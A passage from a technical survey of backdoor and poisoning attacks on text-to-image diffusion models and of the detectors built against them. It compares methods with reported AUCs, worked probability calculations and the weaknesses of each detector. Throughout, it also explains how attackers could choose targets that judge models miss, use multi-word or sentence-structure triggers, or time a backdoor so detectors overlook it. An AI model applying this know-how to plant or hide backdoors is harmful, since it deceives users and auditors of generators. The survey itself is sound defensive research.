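Soft-TIFA's score depends heavily on which kind of average is used. Suppose the probabilities for four elements are 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.75, which is roughly the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is only 0.47 because a single bad element lowers it sharply. BlackMirror's rule is more extreme because its result depends only on the most stable deviation, however many elements match.

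These tests check only for what the prompt requested. They would detect the missing dog in the umbrella example, but not the tree or a patch in the corner. Finding additions requires an open-ended question, such as the one BlackMirror uses to identify the objects in the image.

Kamath and colleagues compared the tests with human judgments. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean separated correct images from incorrect ones with an AUC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, which modestly supports checking elements one at a time. With VQAScore, the scores from each of three vision-language models used as judges agreed well with people's for generators older than the judge, but less well for newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. A service that uses BlackMirror would therefore need to recheck its judge whenever it adopts a new generator.

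Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model related to BlackMirror's judge, sometimes accepts images that people judged incorrect, a weakness that matters more against an attacker. The model accepted 95.0% of the images that people considered correct, but it also accepted 18.8% of the incorrect images from a generator fine-tuned to follow prompts and 34.7% of the incorrect ones in a second set.

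The second set was different because another vision-language model had chosen each image as the best of 16, so the incorrect images that remained tended to have errors that vision-language models overlook. The error rates don't transfer directly to BlackMirror, because many of the prompts involved counts, colours and positions, which are harder to judge than the presence of a cat. But an attacker could make a similar selection by trying many backdoor targets and keeping the ones that a popular judge misses. The judge's accuracy on ordinary images would be a poor guide to its accuracy on those targets.

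### Triggers that deleting objects can remove

The second step works only if the trigger is still in the prompt after BlackMirror has deleted the matched objects. BadT2I's trigger stays in because it is an invisible character, not an object. A trigger also stays in when it is part of the phrase that the backdoor replaces. In the EvilEdit test, "beautiful cat" produced a zebra. The image contained no cat, so the word "cat" stayed in every variant of the prompt. "Latte", the trigger for VillanDiffusion, likewise stays in because the attacker's picture contains no latte.

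The method is less reliable when the backdoor depends on the word for an object that the image correctly shows. Another of BackdoorDM's examples turns "dog" into "dog and a zebra". The dog is in both the prompt and the image, so BlackMirror treats it as a matched object and may delete the word from its prompt variants. A backdoor that needs that word then stops adding the zebra, which makes the zebra look like an accident. If each variant had an even chance of keeping "dog", all five would keep it only about 3% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't test an attack that adds an object.

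Triggers made of several ordinary words raise the same difficulty. Naseh and colleagues used "president" together with "writing", and deleting "president" removes half of the trigger. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a combination of meanings as its trigger, so there is no fixed word that a defender could be sure to keep.

The defender could try to fix this by recording which words each variant kept. If the zebra appears in every variant that mentions a dog and in no other, it depends on the dog, and its absence from the other variants shouldn't rule out a backdoor. But deviations not caused by a backdoor follow the same pattern. For example, trees may appear in exactly the variants that mention a road. The defender would still need to know how often a clean model puts a zebra next to a dog.

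### Harmless deviations that persist

In Li and colleagues' results, the second step cut the false positive rate from 93% to 15%, which shows that most harmless deviations are unstable. Some of the remaining false alarms would probably remain however many images were added. Going from one image to five lowered the false positive rate from 25.0% to 14.3% for BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack and from 56.3% to 28.1% for VillanDiffusion. For BadT2I's patch, the rate fell from 32% to 16% with three images and then stayed there. For Rickrolling's black-and-white backdoor, it was 20% with either one image or five, evidently because the generator or the judge kept making the same harmless mistake.

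Question-based tests show which mistakes ordinary generators make. Kamath and colleagues had people check images from eight models, using prompts with three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions. The best result came from Qwen-Image, using prompts that a language model had expanded. It got 85.3% of the elements right, but only 35.8% of the prompts completely right. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the closest of the eight to the version on which Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror, got 33.7% of elements and 2.5% of whole prompts right.

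Generators make some kinds of error more often than others. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time, but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. The four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art also had trouble with counting and with actions such as chasing. This favors BlackMirror in its current form, because a good generator seldom leaves out an object by accident. A version extended to actions or numbers could catch the "three dogs" backdoor, but it would also encounter far more errors that no backdoor caused.

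Such errors can persist across many images. Bhatnagar had people look through up to eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 398 prompts, stopping at the first correct one. They found no correct image for 21% of the prompts, or for 48% of the 79 prompts that specified a position. In automatic tests with human checks, both this model and a version fine-tuned to follow prompts failed on 13 prompts, even after as many as 128 attempts each. The original model failed on some prompts in all 1,024 attempts, including one for a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

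Bhatnagar kept the prompt the same and changed only the starting noise, whereas BlackMirror also deletes objects, which may make a difficult prompt easier. The errors may also have differed from one image to the next. Still, a generator can fail at the same request almost every time without anyone having tampered with it.

Innocent additions can be just as stable if the generator learned them in training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately taught generators such an addition in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. They trained the generators with the help of a vision-language model that rewrote the prompts of failed images, and they instructed it to add warm sunset light to every rewrite. At the start, 2.2% of the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated during training showed a sunset. With two existing training methods, the share rose above 80% by the fifth round,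 and with a variant of one of them it reached 98% within two rounds. At 98%, if the images are independent, all five of BlackMirror's variants would show a sunset about 90% of the time.

The sunset was introduced for the experiment, but milder changes appeared without it. By default, the vision-language model added unrequested settings or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites, and the generators learned to replace plain backgrounds with the added scenery.

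If BlackMirror's judge listed "sunset" as an object, the detector would mistake this tendency to add sunsets for a backdoor and flag harmless prompts. But the tendency has no trigger, so sunsets also appear in images from unrelated prompts, where a backdoor's target should be rare. A defender could tell the two apart by generating images from unrelated prompts and checking them for the same object, which BlackMirror does not do.

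## Changes to what the prompt leaves open

When a backdoor changes only a feature that the prompt doesn't specify, such as a person's age or the colour of a wall, the triggered image still matches its prompt. The only sign of the attack is that the attacker's chosen age or colour appears too often, so a defender has to count how often it appears and know the normal rate.

### Backdooring Bias

Naseh and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could cheaply use such a backdoor for propaganda or hidden advertising. Each trigger is a pair of ordinary words, and the chosen feature is meant to appear when the prompt contains both. To test six of these backdoors in Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, they generated 20 images for each of 300 prompts containing both words. They used the vision-language model LLaVA to check every image for the feature. The last column shows how often the feature appeared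 when the prompt contained only the first word.

| Trigger words | Chosen feature | Clean model, both words | Backdoored model, both words | Backdoored model, first word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 20.4% |
| professor, cinematic | Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 33.9% |
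| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 13.4% |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 42.6% |

Naseh and colleagues summarise this as a four- to eightfold increase. That is about right for five of the six backdoors, but the sixth made old people only 1.6 times as common. Average CLIP similarity between prompt and image hardly changed. On triggered prompts, the backdoored and clean models' scores differed by at most 0.1, and typical scores were around 20.

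*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, puts the cost of an attack at $10 to $15. The 2024 version of the paper put it at $12.80 to $17.80. The 2024 estimate covers making the poisoned images and captions but not training a model, which somebody else might do in a data-poisoning attack.

The trigger words are everyday ones so that innocent users will set off the backdoor by accident, but that may not happen often with these pairs. The researchers searched two large collections of real user prompts and found too few containing both words, so they had GPT-4 write all the test prompts containing both.

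People and LLaVA could both find the features when they knew what to look for. On images from the top-hat attack, both reported a rate of 73.4%, although they disagreed about 9.6% of the images. These disagreements evidently cancelled out, which helps a defender who needs only the overall rate.

Nobody tested whether ordinary users would notice the changes. Naseh and colleagues assume that users overlook other details when an image matches its prompt, and that a rate close to 100% would look suspicious. They tried one automatic check, which sorted the images' latent representations into two clusters. For the doctor backdoor, the triggered prompts split 70.2% to 28.1% between the clusters, compared with 58.7% to 42.6% in the clean model. It is hard to say how well this worked, because the defender had to know the trigger words already and the published shares don't add up to 100%.

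### How many images a defender needs

A defender can't detect the backdoor from one image, because the prompt allows any value of the feature and clean models also draw bald presidents. With several images, the defender can compare how often a value appears with how often it normally does.

Suppose a feature is normal in 10% of images and appears in 3 of 5. The probability of seeing it at least three times by chance is

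10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86%. This would be fairly good evidence if the defender had suspected that feature from the start. A defender who doesn't know the target has to check hair, clothes, ages, walls and much else. With 1,000 independent features, each normal in 10% of images, chance alone would produce about nine false alarms.

Now suppose the feature appears in 12 of 20 images. The share is still 60%, but the probability of at least 12 by chance is

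Σₖ₌₁₂²⁰ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000000058,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 20. That is about one in 17 million. A defender who checked 1,000 features this way would expect a false alarm in only one of every 17,000 audits.

A defender needs far more images to detect a feature that the clean model already draws often. For a defender who tests a single feature, accepts a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 and wants a 90% chance of detection, a standard sample-size formula gives roughly 23 images from each model for the female professor. It gives about 150 for the old Chinese person, which the clean model draws more often.

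Generating more images per prompt doesn't help a defender find an unknown trigger, because testing every candidate would take too long. Pairing 1,000 nouns with 100 verbs gives 100,000 candidate triggers, and 20 images for each would come to two million. At four seconds an image, that would take one machine about three months. False alarms would be rare. Even checking ten features per pair would produce only about 0.06 false alarms in total if each feature normally appeared in 10% of images.

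### What to compare with

The best reference is a clean copy of the same model run on the same prompts. Without a clean copy, the defender can remove the suspected trigger from the prompt and see whether the frequency falls. For the doctor backdoor, the frequency falls from 80.8% to 33.9% when the prompt no longer mentions reading.

This can understate a backdoor's effect or suggest a backdoor where there is none. Removing "cinematic" from the professor prompts lowers the share of women by only 9 points, because the backdoor has also affected prompts that contain "professor" alone. The clean model draws a woman for just 14.7% of those prompts, so comparing the two models would reveal the change. But the clean model also draws an old person for 32.1% of prompts with "Chinese" alone and 43.9% of those that also contain "eating". A defender without a clean model might attribute this 12-point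 difference to a trigger, although it comes from an ordinary association between the words and the images.

### A logo with no trigger

Removing the trigger doesn't help against an attack that has none. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model add a company's logo to its images whatever the prompt says. The researchers blended a logo into training images whose captions didn't mention it, and assumed that victims would download the collection to train their own generators. This is poisoning rather than a backdoor in the strict sense, but it also changes a feature the prompt doesn't specify.

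They tested eight invented logos with Stable Diffusion XL, training it on either 3,000 varied images from Midjourney or a deck of 78 tarot cards. They then generated 100 images from new prompts and searched them with an automatic logo detector. When every training image carried the logo, it appeared in 45.0% of images from the Midjourney-trained models and 39.7% from the tarot-trained ones. When a quarter of the training images carried it, the rates were 10.5% and 14.3%. The match between prompt and image was practically unchanged, with a CLIP similarity of 0.313 instead of 0.314.

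People who inspected 25 poisoned and 25 original training images seldom marked the poisoned ones as manipulated, even though they had been told that some images were altered. They easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted in. GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the poisoned images than people did, but it also wrongly rejected nearly as many originals. In a separate test, people with a reference copy of the logo checked generated images in which the automatic detector had found it, and they agreed with the detector in 85% of cases.

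The victim has one possible reference, the model before training. It is imperfect because the training was supposed to change the images, and a model trained on tarot cards will differ from the original in many ways.

Unlike baldness, an invented logo almost never appears in normal images, so finding the same unfamiliar symbol in two unrelated images is already suspicious. If the logo appears in 10.5% of images and the images are independent, a set of 50 has a 97% chance of containing it at least twice. But it is hard to recognise that a small mark on a backpack in one image matches a mark on a wall in another. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could pick out the repeated logo when they showed it several images together and asked about the whole set. They give examples but no detection rate, and leave a cheaper version of the method for later work.

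They also tried tying the logo to a word. When 5% of the training images carried the logo, all of them pictures of backpacks, it appeared in 48.5% of the test images. A trigger makes the attack much more efficient but also gives the defender something to remove from the prompt.

### A logo that appears only after editing

A defender can also count the right feature too early, before the image has been edited. Many users generate an image with one model and then edit it with another. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a logo too faint to see in the first image can lead the editing model to draw it plainly. For example, a user who asks the editor to add a car may get a Mercedes.

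Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One runs an image service and hides a logo in each image before returning it, while the other distributes a poisoned generator that produces images with the logo already hidden in them. For each of six logos, they used 100 pairs of generation and editing prompts, with every edit chosen to relate to the logo. Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT Image 1.5 made the edits, and they used a vision-language model to check whether the logo appeared in the result.

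With the dishonest service, the logo appeared in 52.3% of images edited by Gemini and 36.5% of those edited by GPT, an average of 44.4%, compared with 2.7% without an attack. The reported average for the poisoned generator is 32.2%, but this counts only images in which the generator had inserted a logo, so the share of all edited images must be lower. The rate also depends on which related edit is requested. In a preliminary test with a hidden Mercedes logo, the logo appeared 45% of the time when the edit asked for a car and only 4% when it asked for a bag.

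The claim that users can't see the hidden logo rests on a formula for the smallest difference an average person can perceive. The study had no human participants.

Sun and colleagues also built a defence that redraws plain backgrounds, where the logo is usually hidden, before the image goes to the editor. They count the defence as successful if no logo is present afterwards, and report success rates of 87.4% against the service and 92.3% against the poisoned generator. If they counted every image, these figures overstate the defence's effect, because about half of the images edited by Gemini had no logo even without it.

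To detect this attack, a defender would have to apply the same edits to images from the suspect generator and a trusted one, then count logos in the edited versions. Counting visible features in the unedited images would miss it. The difference between 2.7% and 44.4% is large enough to detect with a modest number of images.

### Measures of a model's overall bias

All of these comparisons depend on choosing a feature to count. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, proposes three measures that don't require this choice. A captioning model describes each image, and a program extracts the objects and other descriptive words from the caption.

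- *Distribution bias* measures how evenly the words are spread. The program counts how often each word appears across all the images, rescales the counts to run from 0 to 1, sorts them and calculates the area under the resulting curve. A few dominant words give a small area, so a lower value means more bias.
- *Jaccard hallucination* compares the objects X in the prompt with the objects Y in the image, using 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, and averages the result over all images.
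- *Generative miss rate* is the share of images that a CLIP classifier judges not to match the prompt.

For the prompt about a dog in an umbrella on a road, an image with a cat, an umbrella, a road and a tree has a Jaccard hallucination of 0.6, because only two of the five distinct objects across the prompt and image appear in both. An image with the dog, umbrella, road and a tree would score 0.25.

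The researchers built backdoored models that favour McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola when the prompt mentions a burger, coffee or a drink. They compared these with clean models on a set of prompts that all contained a trigger and on a general set in which only 2.4% did. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Measure | Clean, all with triggers | Backdoored, all with triggers | Clean, general prompts | Backdoored, general prompts |
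|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution bias (lower = more biased) | 12.13 | 4.27 | 7.12 | 7.76 |
| Jaccard hallucination | 0.726 | 0.847 | 0.656 | 0.713 |
| Generative miss rate | 1.1% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 5.1% |

All three measures change clearly when every prompt contains a trigger. On the general prompts, the backdoored model scores as slightly less biased than the clean one on distribution bias. This error was larger with another generator, Kandinsky, where the value rose from 4.51 to 9.18. The clean models already drew so many men that men dominated the word counts, so a few extra logos made little difference.

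Comparing the counts of individual words with the clean model's worked better. Even on the general prompts, "green" appeared 183 more times and "cup" 192 more times, and both words suggest Starbucks. On the burger prompts, "McDonald's" went from 0 appearances to 933. The totals are useful for ranking models, and *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applies the same three measures to over 100 models. But a single total for a model, like a single score for an image, can hide a change to one feature.

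### AutoDebias

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, go back to individual features but have a vision-language model suggest which ones to count. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks at several images from a suspicious prompt and lists features that seem to appear unusually often, along with alternatives, such as hair for a bald head. The system then treats a feature as a planted bias if it appears in at least three images and

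(images with the feature / all images) − expected frequency > 0.6.

This rule is right to compare a frequency with a reference, but its fixed limit of 0.6 does not account for the number of images. Suppose a feature has an expected frequency of 10%. If it appears in 4 of 5 images, the difference is 0.7 and AutoDebias flags it, although chance would produce this about once in 2,200 tries. If it appears in 12 of 20, the difference is only 0.5 and AutoDebias does not flag it, although chance would produce this only about once in 17 million tries. At the average rates that Naseh and colleagues measured, the rule would flag only the doctor backdoor, with a difference of 0.626. The female professor backdoor would fall just below the limit, at 0.599.

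The rule also depends on an accurate expected frequency, but when Cai and colleagues describe the detection step, they don't explain how to estimate that frequency.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on 17 biases they had planted in Stable Diffusion 2 with Naseh and colleagues' method, including mohawks, cowboy hats, red glasses and Nike T-shirts. Detection accuracy was 68.1% with three images, 78.6% with five and 91.6% with ten. OpenBias, an earlier detector designed for biases that models pick up from ordinary training data, averaged 31.1%, but it has scores for only two of the five groups of features. Cai and colleagues add that Naseh and colleagues also found OpenBias unreliable against planted biases.

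Real use would probably be harder than this test for three reasons. People had selected test images that clearly showed the planted feature, whereas a defender would get whatever the model produced. The planted biases were also strong. On average, the features appeared in 86% to 90% of the poisoned models' images, depending on which vision-language model counted them. AutoDebias also looked at successive groups of images from a set of 30 and kept the group with the strongest bias. This makes a planted feature easier to find, but it should also make chance clusters look like attacks, and the paper gives no separate false positive rate.

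AutoDebias then retrains the model to produce the alternatives. Average bias rates fell to 11.8%, 15.7% or 20.4%, again depending on the judge. The judges' results sometimes differed widely for a single feature. After the retraining, one judge detected red ties in none of the images and another in 43.3%.

A repair that drives a rate to zero may also overcorrect. For the planted age bias, two of the three judges found the target age in none of the repaired model's images. If a clean model would have drawn some people of that age, the repaired model has a new bias in the opposite direction. A repair should aim for the clean model's frequency, which again requires a reference.

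### What a list of objects would show

BlackMirror might list a logo as a new object. The captioning model in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* evidently recognised McDonald's hundreds of times. But an invented logo has no name, and a vision-language model describing a picture may list a backpack and omit the logo on its pocket.

BlackMirror requires the logo to appear in all five test images. A logo that appears in 45% of images would meet this requirement only about 2% of the time, even if the model listed the logo every time it appeared.

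Added clothing gives mixed results. A top hat is a distinct object that few people would expect on Einstein. Naseh and colleagues found it in 74.3% of 1,000 images generated from the fixed prompt "Einstein writing a letter", so five images would all show it about 23% of the time. A Nike T-shirt is harder to identify as planted because most boys in ordinary pictures wear a shirt, and only the brand is different. A detector that lists "shirt" as a new object will find one just as reliably in harmless images.

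A defender could add questions such as "Is the person old?" to record features that a list of objects leaves out. But a stable answer would not prove that the model has a backdoor, since every person in a picture has some age. The defender would need to know how often each answer normally occurs.

A planted bias may have no single visual feature that a defender could check for. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that shifts the prompt's embedding in a general direction and adapts the shift to each prompt, so the change looks different in different scenes. A shift towards sadness, for instance, might appear as rain in one image and a frown in another. Neither rain nor frowns would be unusually common, so to detect the bias a defender would have to think of counting sad images.

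## Signs of a partial change inside the model

A defender who can read a generator's internal signals can look for a backdoor without guessing whether the attacker's target is bald heads, logos or sad faces, because any trigger has to change the computation that produces the picture. Harmless words also change that computation, so every detection method needs a standard for what counts as a normal change.

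### Attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, built the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image diffusion models. They recorded the cross-attention map of every token, averaged over 50 denoising steps. In harmless prompts the maps differ from word to word, but when the prompt contained a trigger, they took on much the same shape, which the researchers called the "Assimilation Phenomenon". The simpler of their two tests measures how far the maps differ from their average:

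F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖,

where L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i, M̄ is the average map, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. Identical maps would give F = 0, so T2IShield flags a prompt when F falls below a threshold. The second test compares the covariance of the maps, using a classifier trained on 3,000 harmless and 3,000 triggered prompts. It therefore needs examples of attacks. T2IShield's best F1 was 88.9%.

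That result came from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks that replace the whole picture. Wang and colleagues say assimilation occurs because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the attacker's content. This makes sense if the attack must stop "umbrella" from affecting the picture. But a patch changes only one corner, and BadT2I's training preserves the effect of every other word, so those words' maps should stay distinct. A style change covers the whole picture but leaves the umbrella where it was. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) found no assimilation in object-replacement backdoors made with textual inversion.

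The T2IShield team later looked at how attention changes over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, concentrated on the end-of-prompt token, which the text encoder adds after the last word and which summarises the prompt. The simpler version of their detector, known as DAA, calculates

Σₜ (‖M_endᵗ⁺¹ − M_endᵗ‖ − average of ‖Mᵢᵗ⁺¹ − Mᵢᵗ‖ over the other tokens)

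for a few early steps t. The sum was mostly positive for harmless prompts and mostly negative for triggered ones. The proposed explanation is that attention normally moves quickly from the summary to the important words, but a trigger ties the model to one learned pattern and slows this down. A second version treats the maps as a network of linked points and models how they influence each other. DAA's average AUC over five attacks was 87.67%.

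The explanation fits whole-image attacks best. With a partial change, attention still has to reach "umbrella" and "road" as usual, so the slowdown should be weaker. DAA also flags only unusually slow changes. In one of Liu and Zhang's tests on BadT2I's patch, DAA's second version had an AUC of 17.5%, so most triggered prompts looked safer than harmless ones, although other researchers report a high score for BadT2I.

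Instead of only observing attention, a defender can disturb it and measure the response. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, do this with a detector called SET. It multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ, so that a layer computes

R^λ = softmax(λS) · V

instead of its normal output R¹. A factor below 1 makes the words' weights more equal, and a factor above 1 strengthens the dominant word. SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and records the mean squared difference between R^λ and R¹ in several layers over the first five denoising steps. A small network learns the typical pattern from 1,000 harmless prompts, and SET flags any prompt that falls too far from the centre of that pattern.

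A simplified case shows why a trigger might alter the response. Suppose one position in the picture attends to only two words, with scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂. Near λ = 1, its output changes at the rate

p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂).

A backdoor that alters the scores or the values therefore alters the rate, even if it alters them at only a few positions. Li and colleagues also prove that triggered and harmless prompts are separable on average near λ = 1, but they assume that the two kinds of prompt differ in average sensitivity. They don't show that a backdoor must cause this difference, and the factors SET uses are far from 1.

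SET's AUC was 99.9% for BadT2I, 92.9% for IBA and 83.4% for EvilEdit. IBA, the attack in *Trigger without Trace* (2025), uses a sentence structure as its trigger. For example, "The child at table drew on big paper" sets off the backdoor, while "The child drew on big paper at table" does not. SET classified only about 65% of prompts correctly for EvilEdit and about the same share for IBA. It ranked the IBA prompts well, but the boundary it had learned from harmless prompts was in the wrong place.

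SET's performance also depends heavily on its settings. Its average AUC was 95.1% with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Using seven denoising steps instead of five lowered the average AUC to 68.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that extra harmless prompts can make the normal region too broad, but that hardly explains a result below chance. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no way to tell which settings will work.

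### Neuron activity

NaviT2I measures how much each word contributes to the activity of the whole network. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, presented it at the ICCV conference in 2025. It replaces one word at a time with an empty padding token, skipping very common words such as "the", and runs only the first denoising step. For word k, it calculates

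V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖,

where c is the prompt, c_k is the prompt without word k, δ is the total change in neuron activity across the layers, and T is the text encoder. Dividing by the change in the embedding allows for the fact that some words matter more to the meaning than others. A trigger should stand out because it changes the network's activity more than its meaning would explain.

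The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the ordinary values, which exclude the top quarter. Suppose six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The ordinary average is 1.0, so the score is 4. Without the last word, it would be about 1.2. (These numbers are invented.)

NaviT2I can stop after one step because the prompt influences the image most in the early steps. When Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and a harmless prompt partway through generation, the finished image matched the first prompt, even if the second was used for more of the steps. On their hardware, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

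They also explain why older detectors miss partial changes. Masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt hardly affected the network under Rickrolling's whole-prompt attack and VillanDiffusion, because the trigger controlled the output. Ordinary words still had an effect under BadT2I and EvilEdit. The table shows AUC in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | What the trigger changes | T2IShield, simple test | T2IShield, covariance test | NaviT2I |
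|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Whole prompt | 95.4% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | Whole picture | 84.8% | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| Rickrolling | Style | 50.3% | 80.2% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | Patch | 51.2% | 62.1% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | Patch | 48.7% | 70.7% | 89.7% |
| Personalisation | Car to dog | 63.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | Cat to another object | 51.2% | 57.8% | 85.5% |

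The sentence trigger was "I like this photo." Masking one of its words leaves most of the trigger in place, so no single word stands out as clearly. A trigger based on sentence structure is even harder to detect because it isn't located in any one word. In the SET tests, NaviT2I's AUC for IBA was only 54.9%. Zhai and colleagues tried to build a similar trigger using Bible-style wording with BadT2I, but the attack worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and activated on 16.3% of harmless ones. They suspected that diffusion models are bad at learning such triggers. IBA avoids this difficulty by training the text encoder instead.

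NaviT2I can also miss a change that develops late. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested it on a personalisation attack that turns a dog into a toy and reported an AUC of 65.8%. The attack barely disturbed the early denoising steps, and the clearest signs appeared in the middle of the process or later.

The threshold is the average score of harmless prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If those scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, about 11.5% of harmless prompts will exceed it. This closely matches the 11.6% false positive rate in Liu and Zhang's patch test.

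### The course of denoising

*Backdoor Sentinel* follows the noise estimates through the run. Its detector, TNC-Detect, measures

TNCₜ = mean squared error between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁,

where ε̂ₜ is the network's noise estimate at step t. In harmless runs, successive estimates are similar. The researchers argue that a trigger pulls the picture away from its normal course at certain steps, which produces a spike.

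The detector computes the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for each step from 500 harmless prompts, then flags a prompt if any monitored step exceeds μₜ + kₜσₜ. The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 at the most variable steps to 6 at the steadiest. Checking many steps makes false alarms more likely, and a fixed low multiplier caused too many in the later, steadier part of the run.

This method doesn't need the weights, so an outside auditor could use it if the company running the model shares its noise estimates. The researchers call this "gray-box" detection. The baseline must match the model's settings. Detection got much worse when the researchers changed the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt, but kept the old baseline. Using a separate baseline for each guidance scale solved the problem.

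AUC was 96.7% for BadT2I's patch with a one-token trigger, 80.4% for EvilEdit and 81.3% for the dog-to-toy attack. The high AUC for the patch is slightly surprising because the error is averaged over the whole grid, so a disturbance confined to one sixteenth of the grid must be sixteen times as strong to raise the average as much as one spread across all of it. The patch evidently disturbs its corner very strongly. EvilEdit may be harder to catch because it gives the U-Net the keys and values of a different object near the start, after which the network can draw that object in the normal way. Denoising would then be fairly ordinary, even though the response to the prompt is unusual.

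An attacker might try to confine the backdoor to the last steps, which TNC-Detect doesn't monitor. When the researchers trained BadT2I's patch only on those steps, the attack never worked. Training it on the earlier steps gave a success rate of 100%, and TNC-Detect then classified 93.5% of prompts correctly. This is good evidence that a backdoor that adds a large patch can't be confined to the last steps, but one that changes colour or fine texture might not need the early steps.

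Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, combine several signals in a detector called NDDL. At each step it summarises the attention, the latent grid and the noise estimate as a list of numbers rₜ, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the grid contains. A network trained only on harmless prompts predicts the next list, r̂ₜ₊₁, and the error is

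Eₜ = (1/d) ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²,

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and takes the highest window as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole run would dilute a brief disturbance.

The method has a theoretical limit that matters for small changes. Let η be the largest error the predictor makes on normal transitions, and let δ be the disturbance that the trigger adds to one step. Li and colleagues show that the error is at most η for a harmless prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one. The two ranges are certain to be separate only if

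‖δ‖ > 2η.

A weaker disturbance may still show up, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. A patch or a small logo could fall below this limit, especially since most of the numbers in rₜ describe the whole grid.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL classified 99.0% of prompts correctly for BadT2I, 98.5% for EvilEdit, 98.2% for both MasqLoRA and Rickrolling, and 96.8% for STEBA, a recent attack designed to reduce the resources needed to train backdoors. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer, NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, but Li and colleagues report results only for Rickrolling on that model.

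Combining all three signals raised accuracy on BadT2I to 99.0%, compared with 63.5% for attention alone, 59.5% for the latent grid alone and 58.7% for the noise estimates alone. The middle steps were the most informative and the early ones the least, although NaviT2I relies entirely on the first step. These findings are compatible because masking a word reveals its influence as soon as the network processes the prompt, while a deviation from the normal course has to build up before a predictor can detect it.

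NDDL learns only from harmless prompts, so it doesn't depend on one known kind of attack, but a rare harmless prompt might also look abnormal. No test of the detectors described so far included a backdoor like Naseh and colleagues', which changes only details the prompt doesn't specify. Such a backdoor could disturb the model very little, because a president with a red tie is a normal picture for it to draw.

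### Scanning an adapter without a triggered prompt

All these detectors need somebody to enter the trigger. TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, examines an adapter before anyone uses it. It puts each token in the text encoder's vocabulary into four simple templates, such as "a photo of {token}", and measures how strongly the adapter responds. For an adapter that changes the U-Net, the score of token w is the median, over templates and layers, of

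‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ · ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖,

where h(w) is the token's embedding and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's corrections to the key and value matrices. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, TokenScanner measures how far each token's embedding has moved. No pictures are needed, and a scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the model has loaded.

The trigger should score highly because of how training changes the matrices. Each training example i adds a correction proportional to δᵢhᵀ, where δᵢ is the error signal and h is the embedding of the word being processed. The trigger appears in many examples with changing words around it, so its contributions accumulate:

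ΔW ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ,

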